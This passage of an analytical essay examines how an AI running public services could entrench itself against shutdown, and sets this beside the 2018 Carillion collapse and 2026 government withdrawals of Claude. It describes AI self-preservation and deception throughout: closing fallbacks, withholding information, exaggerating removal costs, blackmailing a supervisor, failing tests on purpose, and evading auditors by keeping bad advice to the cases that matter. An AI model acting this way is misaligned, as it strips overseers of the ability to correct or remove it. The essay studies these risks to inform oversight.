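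AI could weaken each of these constraints. If AI systems produced most of the country's wealth, taxes on them could replace taxes on wages. Human police and soldiers may refuse an order because they have relatives in the crowd, but automated police and weapons would not have that reason to refuse. Officials also use judgement when they apply the law, and they can question an instruction or warn the public about it. Schneier and Sanders describe civil servants as ballast, because there are many of them and they have long careers, which makes it hard for a new leader to change the government's behaviour overnight. If AI systems did the civil servants' work, a leader might be able to make such a change by editing a prompt.

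This dependence can develop without anyone plotting it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are adopting it, and because they expect it to give them more control than human officials do. Citizens may get better services for years while their influence declines. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could eventually be permanent, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

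The argument is theoretical, and its closest real parallel is the oil state, which can fund itself from oil and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states are often less responsive to their people, but not always. Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found the oil. Votes also keep their legal force when voters stop working for the state, but it is harder to know whether a government would go on respecting them if it could safely ignore them.

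Losing staff or records makes it more harmful to shut down the AI. The loss of the human check affects a shutdown differently, because ministers become less likely to hear about the AI's misconduct or to face consequences for tolerating it.

### Who would want it switched off

People would gain or lose very different amounts if an AI were switched off, which is easy to miss when the question is whether "we" could do it. Suppose the benefits office's AI pays 95 percent of claimants a week earlier than the clerks did and wrongly refuses the other 5 percent. Most claimants would be worse off after a shutdown, while those the AI refused would have little to lose and might get a fair hearing. A minister who had promised faster payments would have to admit a mistake. The supplier would lose a contract, and former clerks might get their jobs back.

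People's experiences of the IRS's 2026 season differed in much the same way. Chen reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, called it "the best season we've ever had". A taxpayer whose electronic refund arrived on time might have agreed with him, but someone whose refund was stuck while a letter sat unopened would not.

People who benefit from an AI have reason to resist losing it, as some users in the US military did with Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Such resistance can be honest. Pensioners who protest against a shutdown because they fear a missed payment are right about the risk, and they may not know about the misconduct that worries the auditors.

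The comparison of C with pH adds up the harms, treating a loss to one person like an equal loss to another, but ministers probably won't weigh them equally. They will hear from the supplier's lobbyists and from the pensioners, who vote in large numbers. The claimants whom the AI wrongly refused may not know that it made a mistake, in which case the ministers' estimate of H will leave out their losses.

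## Deliberate entrenchment by a misaligned AI

An AI deliberately entrenches itself when it makes an agency more dependent on it in order to become harder to remove. For example, it might recommend that the agency save on storage by getting rid of its paper records. If the agency got rid of them only because a budget officer wanted the savings, the result would be ordinary dependence. The AI need not have anything like human feelings to act for this purpose. It did so if it would have given different advice had the advice not affected its own removal.

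Refusing a shutdown order is different from entrenchment, which happens before anyone gives the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal by inserting requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work. The seven models tested could check whether each request really came from their operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Sometimes they doubted that the request was genuine or wanted to finish the job first, but often they carried on without giving a reason. An operator can detect this kind of failure because the AI keeps running after the order. An entrenched AI might be willing to obey any order to stop, but keep running because its operators are afraid to give one.

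An AI that entrenches itself would not need to threaten anyone, as it would in open extortion, and officials might be grateful for its advice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the best-known example of extortion, an experiment by Lynch and colleagues. Anthropic's model Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

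### What it could look like in an agency

Most entrenchment would probably look like routine office work. The AI might advise an agency to close its paper backup, or to cancel the yearly exercise in which clerks work without it. It might favour a design for a new payment system that only it could run over one that others could run too. It might take on work nobody had assigned to it, such as sorting another department's claims, until that department's staff forgot how. It could also withhold information, for example by leaving the last trained clerk's upcoming retirement out of its staffing report.

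*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has worked with research programmes for five years and wants to preserve and expand human knowledge. To stay in place, it makes itself seem more indispensable than it is, withholds information that would make it easier to replace, and creates dependencies. A government therefore could not rule out entrenchment just by giving its AI a good goal like this one. A second version of this AI has no interest in its own survival but may still resist a shutdown it considers unjustified, because its work would suffer.

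### Why so many aims favour staying on

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different goals would share a reason to avoid shutdown. An AI that is switched off cannot pay pensions, win at chess or collect computing power. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom claimed more generally that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Thorstad cites Bostrom and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the related idea that powerful AI agents could seek power.

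Thornley proves three theorems about agents that know people can switch them off with a button. Roughly, the first is that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it. The second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether someone presses it. The third, which is the closest to entrenchment, is that a patient agent will give up something it values now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

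Suppose an AI expects ministers to consider replacing it in five years, when its remaining work would be worth 100 to it. By persuading the agency to give up a fallback today, it can cut the chance of removal from 50 percent to 10 percent. That reduction is worth about 24 to it now if it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, but little more than 1 if it values each year at half the year before. The more patient AI would accept a good deal of extra work, and some risk of discovery, to get rid of the fallback. The less patient one would have little reason to try, but it would also be poorly suited to long-term work such as planning pensions.

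An AI might also come to value staying on for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a system that learns its goals from people's choices can mistake a means for an end. In the paper's simplest example, even a slight mistake of this kind makes the system stay at an intermediate step and never reach the goal. If an agency rewarded its AI for every hour without an outage, because outages hurt claimants, the AI might learn to value running without interruption even when claimants would be better off if it stopped.

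An AI might choose entrenchment over open resistance to avoid suspicion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI less powerful than people would have reason to hide its goals. A refusal or an open threat would raise ministers' suspicion (p). Advice to close a paper backup would hardly raise it, and following that advice increases the harm from a shutdown (C). Officials also approve each step themselves. But entrenchment is slow, and officials can ignore the AI's advice.

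### The assumptions behind the argument

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems may avoid shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that existing arguments support the much stronger claim that it is hard to build a capable AI that would stop, when asked, before causing an existential catastrophe.

His first objection is that an AI may have many goals at once. If it wants both to pay pensions and to respect ministers' wishes, scheming to stay on would serve the first goal but damage the second. Whether it entrenches itself depends on how much weight it gives to each goal, which Bostrom's thesis does not specify. The objection applies strongly to public services because any developer of an AI administration would try to give it some respect for its overseers. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that respect to be missing or too weak.

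Thorstad's second objection is that an existential catastrophe would defeat most goals an AI might have, including its concern for people. This matters less here because the argument about leverage is strongest when the misconduct is moderate. An AI that steers contracts to its suppliers, for example, doesn't destroy anything it needs.

Thornley's mathematics assumes that an agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request can change an AI's choice in the same way. The AI learns from the request that people expect something bad to happen if it continues, and it may also care about doing as they ask.

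This reply is weaker against entrenchment, because an AI that advises against a fallback has not yet received a request to shut down. It could be willing to obey such a request while making it less likely. Still, an AI that cared about its overseers' wishes would know that they want to keep the option of removing it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues defined a "corrigible" agent as one that should, among other things, preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Thorstad sets that requirement aside and focuses on whether agents obey shutdown requests and refrain from preventing them.

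The other proof Thorstad examines, by Krakovna and Kramár, concerns situations that an AI never met in training. They assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have made it perform perfectly in training. For every such set that favours shutting down in the new situation, they can swap two of the rewards to get an equally likely set that favours staying on. When there are many ways to stay on, the AI is therefore unlikely to accept shutdown. Thorstad objects that learning does not work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one, and current models also carry lessons over to new cases. The objection is convincing, although a model can also carry over bad habits.

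One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between running for a long time and a short time, which would remove this reason for entrenchment. Thorstad thinks this could make agents perform much worse. In a simple game where an agent can earn more by making the game last longer, an agent trained this way chooses the longer game only some of the time. A government might gladly accept worse performance from a system that runs pensions, since it does not want the AI to decide how long to stay in charge.

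### How models behave when they face replacement

The theory does not establish how often real systems behave this way. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance. He adds that the experiment tested a single task in which staying on did no serious harm.

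Biased advice about replacing an AI system is closer to entrenchment than an interrupted maths test is. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the installed system and once as the replacement. An unbiased adviser would give the same answer both times. In more than 40 percent of cases, each of 13 models recommended keeping the old system when playing it and switching to the new one when playing that. They often invented switching costs when playing the installed system and dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

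Rates varied from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which made either choice easiest to defend. Some of this caution was reasonable, since models acting as neutral judges also tended to keep the old system when the gap was small. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that accepts every replacement gives no useful advice about which ones are better. In a second test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse scores.

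Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, gave 15 models tools and had a simulated person hand them decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or give up access to a system. The agents delayed, argued against or blocked the outcome the person needed in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 percent of those cases the outcome never happened. The rate of delaying, arguing or blocking was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. In many of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues count as delay but concede can be reasonable.

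To find out what the agents were protecting, they also compared versions of the same task.

| Task | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | 21% mislabelled when it would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or an employee |
| Take a short knowledge test | 24% failed on purpose when a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
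| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% resisted | 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes |
| Carry out a cost cut | 51% resisted when it would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

In the first two tasks, the agents behaved worse when their own position was at stake. In the last two, they seem to have been protecting the work or the people who relied on it. An AI that resists removal from a benefits office might therefore be trying to protect the claimants, and it might resist more strongly the more they depend on it.

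When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to judge themselves or advise on their own future, 65 percent of the self-preservation was covert. An agent could submit a biased recommendation while appearing to do what the person had asked. Checks on tool use flagged only about a quarter of these cases.

No experiment appears to have shown an AI building up an institution's dependence on it to avoid removal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". Neither of the self-preservation studies it assessed looked for subtle or long-term ways of preventing shutdown. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests whether models foster reliance, for example by undermining a user's other relationships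 or doing the user's thinking. But it concerns individuals rather than institutions, and a chatbot could encourage people to rely on it without aiming to avoid removal.

A proper test would need to have an AI advise a simulated agency over many months of decisions. The AI would learn in half the runs that the agency might replace it, and in the other half that its position was secure. If it closed more fallbacks when it faced replacement, that would be evidence of entrenchment.

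### Advice against keeping a paper payment process

Suppose a benefits agency prints a list of claimants every month and trains staff at its local offices to pay them in cash. Its AI recommends closing this scheme, correctly pointing out that nobody has used it for six years, that the training is expensive, and that 3 percent of people got the wrong amount in the last trial run.

In the invented example of a shutdown, losing payments for a week did 25 units of harm, and a substitute ready within two days would prevent all of it. If the agency has a 2 percent chance each year of having to switch the AI off, the paper scheme prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm a year. If the scheme costs the equivalent of 0.3 units a year, the agency should keep it. With a 1 percent chance, the scheme prevents only 0.25 units a year, and the agency should close it. The recommendation therefore depends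 on how likely the AI is to need removing, and the agency should above all avoid asking the AI for that estimate.

An AI could also get this wrong without meaning to, because models tend to favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75 percent of the models' top-five lists and usually came first when it did. When the researchers gave a job an AI-related title and changed nothing else, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 percent. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that most of the older models tested chose an algorithm over a human expert for a prediction task after seeing how well each had performed. A model with these biases might advise against a paper scheme run by clerks even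 if it had nothing to gain.

Auditors could separate the two explanations by changing who benefits. They could ask a copy of the model to review the same paper scheme at an agency that uses a rival supplier's AI. If the copy has a general preference for AI, it should recommend closing that scheme too. It would be much more suspicious if the copy recommended keeping paper as a safeguard against the rival but not against itself. Auditors could also tell a copy that the agency had already decided to replace it, and see whether it then recommended keeping the paper scheme. However, a capable model might recognise such a test. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was being evaluated, its rate of self-serving reversals fell from 33 to 20 percent.

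The auditors should also look at the AI's record. Suppose an honest adviser would recommend closing 60 percent of the fallbacks it reviewed, and an entrenching one would recommend closing 90 percent. An auditor who began with a 10 percent suspicion should raise it to only 14 percent after one recommendation to close, but to over 85 percent after ten in a row, if the cases were independent. A careful AI could avoid raising suspicion by recommending closure at the honest rate and giving bad advice only on the fallbacks that mattered most. The auditors would then have to check whether its mistakes tended to make the AI harder to remove.

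Questioning a model may reveal very little about its hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to argue against shutting down AI systems whenever its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompt failed to distinguish it from an honest control model. The two could be told apart by training each a little further on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only 5 percent of its parameters, because the model with the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster. Auditors might one day use this method on an agency's AI, but they would need to know what behaviour to look for, and nobody has yet measured how often the method gives a wrong answer.

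One of the examples Kane and colleagues used to train the model shows how reasonable such advice can sound. An executive wants to cancel an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year. The AI objects that engineers would need 8 to 12 hours a week to do the work by hand, at a cost of about $180,000 a year. But its weekly figures imply a rate of $400 an hour. At $100 an hour, the work would cost between about $42,000 and $62,000 a year, so cancelling the tool would save money. Someone who redid the sum would catch the mistake without deciding whether the AI meant to mislead anyone.

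The strongest evidence would come from how the AI handled information it already had. If the trial run of the paper scheme had paid 99 percent of people correctly and the AI reported 97 percent, a simple error could explain the difference, but that explanation would be much harder to accept if the AI had also deleted the original results.

### Whether the motive matters once the agency depends on the AI

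The AI's motive doesn't change C, but it does affect whether ministers can trust the AI's estimates of C. Suppose they expect 60 units of harm from leaving it on, and a shutdown would really do 50. If the AI reports 80 and they believe it, they will leave it running by mistake. An honest AI could make the same error, but it should sometimes underestimate C too, whereas an entrenching AI would have a reason to exaggerate every time. Such an AI would also have had a reason to say little about the harm of losing payments before the agency closed the paper scheme, and to emphasise it afterwards. If the agency kept the AI's old reports, comparing them with the later ones might reveal the motive.

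The motive also affects how the AI is likely to respond to withdrawal. An AI that acquired its position through drift might help train its successors, whereas one that had worked for years to become hard to remove would have a reason to obstruct them or retaliate. But honest systems may also resist, as the agent with the clinic's notes suggests, and resistance on behalf of the task responds to different measures than self-preservation does. Zhang and colleagues found that when agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent. Resistance on behalf of the task did not change in that comparison, but it roughly halved, from 12 to about 6 percent of episodes, when the work was less likely to fail without the agent. An agency whose AI is worried about claimants could therefore reassure it by showing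 it that a paper scheme works, whereas an entrenching AI would have a reason to find fault with the scheme.

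## Carillion's collapse in 2018 and the rescue the government refused

An AI that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to exaggerate the harm of removing it, just as a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate the harm of letting it fail. In January 2018 Carillion, a British construction and facilities management company, told the government that its failure would endanger workers and the public, and asked for £223 million to keep it going until April. The government refused, and instead paid to keep Carillion's services running while a public official wound up the company.

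The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined the government's actions and left the conduct of Carillion's directors to other inquiries.

### What Carillion did for the government

When it failed, Carillion employed about 18,200 people in the UK and had around 420 contracts with public bodies, a number the auditors had to estimate because the records were incomplete. It maintained 50 prisons in the south of England, 49,300 homes in Northern Ireland and, with partners, about 320 military sites. It also looked after hundreds of schools and was building two large hospitals.

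Most of this work was less urgent than dispatching ambulances. A school can stay open for weeks with overgrown grounds, but not for long without heating. The auditors report that schools, hospitals and military bases would have had to cut back or close if all the work had stopped. Premise 1 of the argument, that losing the services does grave harm quickly, therefore held for at least some of Carillion's services.

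Premise 2, that no substitute can take over in time, was weaker. Carillion was central government's sixth largest supplier, but it had about 11 percent of central government's construction work and 6 percent of its facilities management. Other companies already did most of this work. Any one school could have found another maintenance firm fairly easily. The difficulty was that several hundred schools, 50 prisons and a number of hospitals would all have needed new suppliers in the same week.

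### The risk rating

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, reviewed its largest suppliers every six weeks and gave each a risk rating of green, amber, red or, most seriously, "high risk". Carillion had been amber since February 2016 because of poor work on a defence contract. Its 2016 accounts showed a profit of £147 million, but on 10 July 2017 it announced that it expected to lose £845 million on its contracts. The announcement surprised officials, who raised the rating to red in September.

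On 17 November Carillion said it expected to break the terms of its loans, and 12 days later the Cabinet Office told the company that it proposed to rate it high risk. Carillion objected, pointing out that officials were already watching it more closely than the rating required, and said its talks with lenders were going well. It also argued that if customers responded to the rating by withholding work, its finances would get worse and the customers would suffer too. On 15 December officials gave way, accepting that the rating would unnerve the lenders and could cause the company to collapse.

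This concession gave up little. A high risk rating mainly meant more information, more meetings and less extra work under existing contracts. By then eight officials could see the same internal figures as Carillion's main lenders, and the Cabinet Office was speaking to the company nearly every day. Procurement rules did not allow the government to use the rating to stop Carillion from bidding for new contracts. Carillion announced £1.9 billion of government work after its July warning, but some of those contracts dated from before it, and in all but one case a partner had to finish the work if Carillion failed.

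There was also a good reason to wait that officials did not give. On 15 December many public bodies had still not finished planning for Carillion's failure. A collapse that week would probably have done more harm than one a month later, so in the terms used earlier, C was still falling.

The Public Accounts Committee was less forgiving. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said the government's papers showed "clear and compelling problems" in the months before the collapse and that the government had had the chance to deal with them, according to Public Finance's *PAC* (2018). The committee later asked the Cabinet Office to consider whether suppliers should be able to appeal against a rating at all, as reported in Building's *The Public Accounts committee has slammed government's approach to outsourcing*. It also worried about high turnover among the officials who look after big suppliers. Carillion had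 no such official from July to October 2017, because the Cabinet Office had decided after the first warning to look for someone with experience of rescuing companies. A more senior official covered the post in the meantime.

### Six months of preparation

The Cabinet Office began planning for Carillion's failure on 20 July 2017, ten days after the first warning. It first had to find out what Carillion did. The government's main contract database left out schools, hospitals, local authorities and the railway infrastructure company Network Rail, so officials asked Carillion itself and had a working list by the end of August. Carillion had no obvious reason to falsify the list, but a government that had to ask a misaligned AI which services relied on it could not trust the answer.

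At the end of September the Cabinet Office asked for a plan for each important central government contract. Many public bodies missed the deadline, and in December the minister wrote to demand the plans by the 20th. 26 bodies eventually sent 65 plans, fewer than the Cabinet Office had wanted. Some were good, such as the hospitals' plans, which gave instructions for each day after a collapse. But 16 of the 26 bodies did not provide a costed preferred option. The other bodies' estimates came to £238 million, of which £147 million was a worst case from Network Rail that the company later said was far too high.

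The largest gap was in schools, which held 312 of the 423 contracts that the auditors could identify. Officials were still seeking information about them when Carillion failed.

The Cabinet Office kept the planning confidential because news of it might have frightened the lenders. Some of it leaked anyway. When Carillion objected to its high risk rating, it complained that its employees had heard about the plans and were worried.

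Carillion did much less to prepare. The Cabinet Office says it asked the company from October onwards to plan for keeping services going, but Carillion wanted to concentrate on its rescue. It did not hire the accountancy firm PwC to plan for its operations until 4 January 2018. Nine days later it told officials that it had been unable to plan properly because the company was too complex and short of money. Carillion warned that its collapse would be disorderly, and its own lack of a plan was part of the reason. It may not have intended this, since directors who are trying to save a company have little time to plan for its collapse, but the neglect made the consequences of letting it fail worse. Later British rules on supplier failure were meant to close this gap in planning.

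### The request for £223 million

Carillion first asked the government for money on 31 December 2017, after its main creditors had said they would lend no more unless it did. It sent four more versions of the request over the next two weeks. By the end it wanted a loan or guarantee of £160 million and permission to pay £63 million of tax late. The banks would lend a further £60 million.

The company also wanted help shedding £2.6 billion of pension liabilities, and it offered a stake in the Midland Metropolitan Hospital project in exchange for up to £125 million towards finishing it. At first it also asked for protection from fines for anything it had done before July 2017, but it soon dropped that request.

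Carillion said its insolvency advisers had told it the government had no contingency plan "fit for purpose". The advisers expected a very disorderly process if the company failed, with no way to manage job losses, interruptions to services or "even the physical safety of workers and the public". The chief executive apologised for the "hard edge" of the company's proposals and partly blamed its creditors. Johnstone (2018), in *Government started planning for Carillion collapse just 10 days after first warning*, reports that MPs on two committees described the requests as a ransom note.

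The warning may well have been sincere. The government's plans had gaps, and the advisers could not have known how well an untried kind of liquidation would work. But the directors and creditors who passed on the warning would gain if ministers believed it.

### The four options

The Cabinet Office, the Treasury and PwC spent about a week estimating the cost of each option. They meant the figures only as a rough guide.

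| Option | What it involved | Estimated cost to government |
|---|---|---|
| Funded liquidation | Wind the company up but pay to keep public services running | £314m to £374m |
| Unfunded insolvency | Let the company fail with no extra money for services | £658m to £678m |
| Early sale | Find buyers for some or all of the UK business first | Between a gain of £49m and a cost of £51m |
| Bridging support | Lend money and defer tax while the company restructured | £233m to £267m |

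An early sale looked cheapest, but finding buyers would probably have taken months and Carillion had only days left. Unfunded insolvency was the most expensive option, at about twice the cost of a funded liquidation. Most of the harm the government feared would therefore have come from services stopping, and it could avoid much of that harm by paying to keep them running.

Bridging support looked about £100 million cheaper than a funded liquidation, but its estimate left out the cost of a later insolvency. Take the middle of each range, £250 million for the support and £344 million for the liquidation. If the government had supported Carillion and the company had failed anyway, the government would have paid for both, a total of £594 million. If Carillion had survived and repaid everything, the support would have cost almost nothing. On those assumptions, support was the better bet only if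 the chance of failure was below about 58 percent. If the government would never have got its money back, even from a company that survived, the chance of failure had to be below about 27 percent. (This assumes that a later liquidation would have cost the same. It might have cost less, since public bodies would have had more time to prepare.)

Officials had little reason to think the odds were that good. On 5 January Carillion thought it needed £275 million to £350 million, and the lenders' advisers told officials that the figure could well be higher. The tax authority doubted that the company would be viable even after restructuring. A draft review for the lenders, which the Cabinet Office did not see before the collapse, estimated that Carillion would need an extra £495 million by August 2019. Carillion's former directors thought that review was too pessimistic.

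PwC also had a financial interest in the choice. It helped estimate the cost of each option, and its staff then managed the liquidation for a forecast £50 million. But its estimate of the cost of liquidation proved much too high, so any bias in that figure would have discouraged the government from choosing the liquidation that PwC was later paid to manage.

### Why the government said no

Officials did not trust Carillion's figures. The July loss contradicted what the company had been telling them, and in September they told it forcefully that it had not been open about how serious its position was. They thought its restructuring plan was poor, and its requests kept changing. They also feared that the money would support projects unrelated to the government, or that providing it would break European rules on state aid.

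They also expected the requests to continue. Carillion offered the government no security for its money and no priority over other creditors. Officials later told the auditors that the other lenders could have threatened to withdraw unless the government put in more. Each payment would have given the government more to lose if the company failed, making the next request harder to refuse. A rescue could therefore have increased Carillion's leverage, much as closing a backup dispatch centre would increase an AI's.

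The last worry was precedent, which the comparison between C and pH leaves out because it treats each decision on its own. The Cabinet Office's list of its most important suppliers included 27 other companies, several of them also in financial trouble. Rescuing Carillion would have given them more reason to expect a rescue and less reason to avoid needing one. A government with several AI systems could face the same problem if each system could find out how ministers had treated the others.

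### Keeping the services without the company

The government prepared for Carillion's liquidation before it refused to fund a rescue. In the week of 8 January, officials set up a crisis centre and got approval from the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Prime Minister. On Sunday 14 January, they told Carillion it would get no support. The lenders pulled out the same day, and on Monday the directors asked the High Court to put the company into liquidation.

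The court appointed the Official Receiver, a public official who winds up failed companies, as liquidator, with PwC staff to help him. He kept Carillion trading, although a liquidator normally shuts a company down and sells what is left. The Insolvency Service, which employs the Official Receiver, told the auditors that no other public limited company had continued to trade while being wound up.

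Carillion's directors lost control immediately, but its workers kept working. That morning the minister announced that "all employees should keep coming to work" and would still get paid, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government protects essential public services as Carillion declares insolvency* (2018). The Cabinet Office provided £150 million so that the Official Receiver could pay wages and suppliers before money came in from customers. Almost every public customer agreed to keep using the services.

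The Cabinet Office found almost no disruption, but it had good reason to want that result, and the auditors report it as the department's view. John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, who had helped to run the operation, told MPs in June that there had not been "a blip in public service", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). Bernard Jenkin was a more independent judge, and his committee of MPs was otherwise very critical of government outsourcing. He called the crisis "well-managed", according to PoliticsHome's *Aggressive costcutting by ministers means Carillion collapse could happen again MPs warn*. He would probably have heard if hospitals had closed or prisons had gone without repairs for weeks.

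The clear exceptions were the two hospitals Carillion was building in Liverpool and the West Midlands. Work stopped while their private investors looked for another builder. Carillion had expected to lose £131 million on the two projects in 2017 alone, so no rival would have wanted to take them on at the old price. Services continued where staff only had to keep doing the same jobs, but finishing the hospitals also required someone to bear the losses.

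Customers then moved their contracts elsewhere one at a time. Carillion had about 255 public contracts when it went into liquidation, and by 23 May only 21 were left. Joint venture partners took over many of the large construction projects, and the Ministry of Justice set up its own company to maintain the prisons. By the end of May, 11,638 of Carillion's UK workers had moved to continuing jobs with other employers and 2,332 had been made redundant.

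### The cost

In May 2018 the Official Receiver's managers forecast that the liquidation would lose £148 million, less than half of the lowest estimate from January. The cost has since fallen much further as the Official Receiver has returned money. In a letter to MPs, the Cabinet Office (2024) put its remaining contribution at £34.75 million, although the repayments listed in the letter would leave £33.75 million. In its *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025*, the Cabinet Office expected to get back another £8.2 million, which would reduce the cost to about £26.5 million, though the figure is not final.

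This is less than a tenth of what officials had expected to pay. The case shows how wrong a hurried estimate can be even when no one is trying to mislead, though one case cannot show that governments usually overestimate such costs. If ministers overestimated the harm from shutting down an AI by a factor of ten, they could tolerate ten times as much expected harm from the AI as they should.

The £26.5 million also excludes losses that fell on other people. The Official Receiver charged customers an extra 20 percent for services during the liquidation, and many disputed the charge. About 11,600 subcontractors had worked directly for Carillion and would not be paid for some of their work. Members of its pension schemes who had not yet retired would get 90 percent of what they were due. Of its 1,148 apprentices, 329 still had no new work at the end of March. The auditors did not compare the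 total cost to society with that of a rescue, so their report does not show that refusing was the cheapest choice for the country as a whole.

Jenkin's committee, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, blamed government purchasing for some of the underlying weakness. Scottish Construction Now's *Carillion collapse 'exposes fundamental flaws in government outsourcing', say MPs* reports the committee's finding that the government's overriding aim in outsourcing was to spend as little as possible while pushing financial risk onto contractors. Public Finance's *Flawed outsourcing approach 'risks another Carillion'* (2018) reports that since the start of 2016 the government had renegotiated more than £120 million of contracts because it had accepted bids below the cost of the work. The committee warned that a collapse like Carillion's could happen again.

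### If the supplier had been an AI

Carillion got its way in December by claiming that the government could not do without it, but the same claim failed in January. In December it asked officials to drop a rating that would have changed little, and their plans were unfinished. In January it wanted a large sum of money, and the plans were nearly ready. A misaligned AI might likewise do best by asking for small things, such as a postponed audit or a milder warning to the agencies that use it. Each request could be reasonable on its own, but together they could leave ministers with little idea of what the system was doing.

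Refusing to rescue Carillion was also easier than shutting down an AI would be. The company was running out of cash and would fail unless the government acted. Ministers could credibly threaten to let it fail because they preferred a funded liquidation to a rescue. An AI administration would keep running until ministers acted to stop it, and they could keep putting that off from week to week.

The most important difference is that the government could remove Carillion's managers and keep its workers. The cooks and engineers who had worked for Carillion on Friday did the same jobs for the Official Receiver on Monday. The incomplete plans for schools mattered so little because the government could fall back on the existing workforce and had enough money to pay it. In an AI administration, the same model might make the decisions and do the work, so removing it would remove the workforce too.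 Even an unfunded insolvency would have been less severe than that, because other companies could still have hired Carillion's former workers.

The government took the same approach when the cloud computing provider UKCloud went into liquidation in 2022. It provided £20 million so that the Official Receiver could keep services going while the company was wound up. If an AI supplier went bankrupt, a liquidator could probably keep its model running in a similar way. But this would not help if the model were misaligned, because ministers would be paying to keep the model they wanted to remove. Unlike Carillion's directors, who were asking for the money, the supplier might be on the ministers' side, and its engineers could help to replace the model.

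Carillion also had rivals already doing the same work, and some of its partners had agreed in advance to take over its share. An agency that had used one AI for ten years might have no rival system ready to run and no partner obliged to step in.

Finally, Carillion could not sabotage the transfer. Once the court had appointed a liquidator, the directors had no authority over the staff, and regulators were already investigating the company. The workers wanted to be paid and had no reason to obstruct the transfer. Carillion knew for months that the government was planning for its failure, and it supplied data for the plans. A misaligned AI with the same warning could corrupt the list of people due a pension or lock out the engineers preparing its replacement.

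## Two withdrawals of AI models in 2026

A government that withdraws an AI model has no workforce to keep on, whereas Britain could keep on Carillion's workers after the company failed. The US government forced two such withdrawals in 2026, both of models made by the AI company Anthropic. The military took about seven months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer on the day it received a government order.

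### The US military's removal of Claude

Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected them, arguing that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the military got six months to phase it out, according to Lyons-Burt's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. He wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg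 Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Hegseth was worried about leverage, but he saw it as the company's rather than the AI's.

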